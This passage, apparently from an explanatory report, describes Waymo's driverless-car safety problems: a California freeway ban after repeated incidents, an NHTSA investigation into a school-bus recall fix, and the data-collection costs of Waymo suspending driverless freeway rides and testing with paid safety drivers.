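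Fixing known failures may not be enough. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News, the department found that the latest incidents happened despite the corrective action after May. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the December 2025 recall, in which cars that had stopped for a bus set off again while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations it is examining occurred after Waymo had installed it.

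In both the flood and freeway cases, Waymo's quickest remedy was to stop driving where the software failed. This prevents further harm, but driverless cars then record nothing in those conditions. Kelety reports that after the November ban, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every market and continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. Each hour of testing needs a paid driver, so the freeway recordings Waymo most needs now cost much more per hour to collect.
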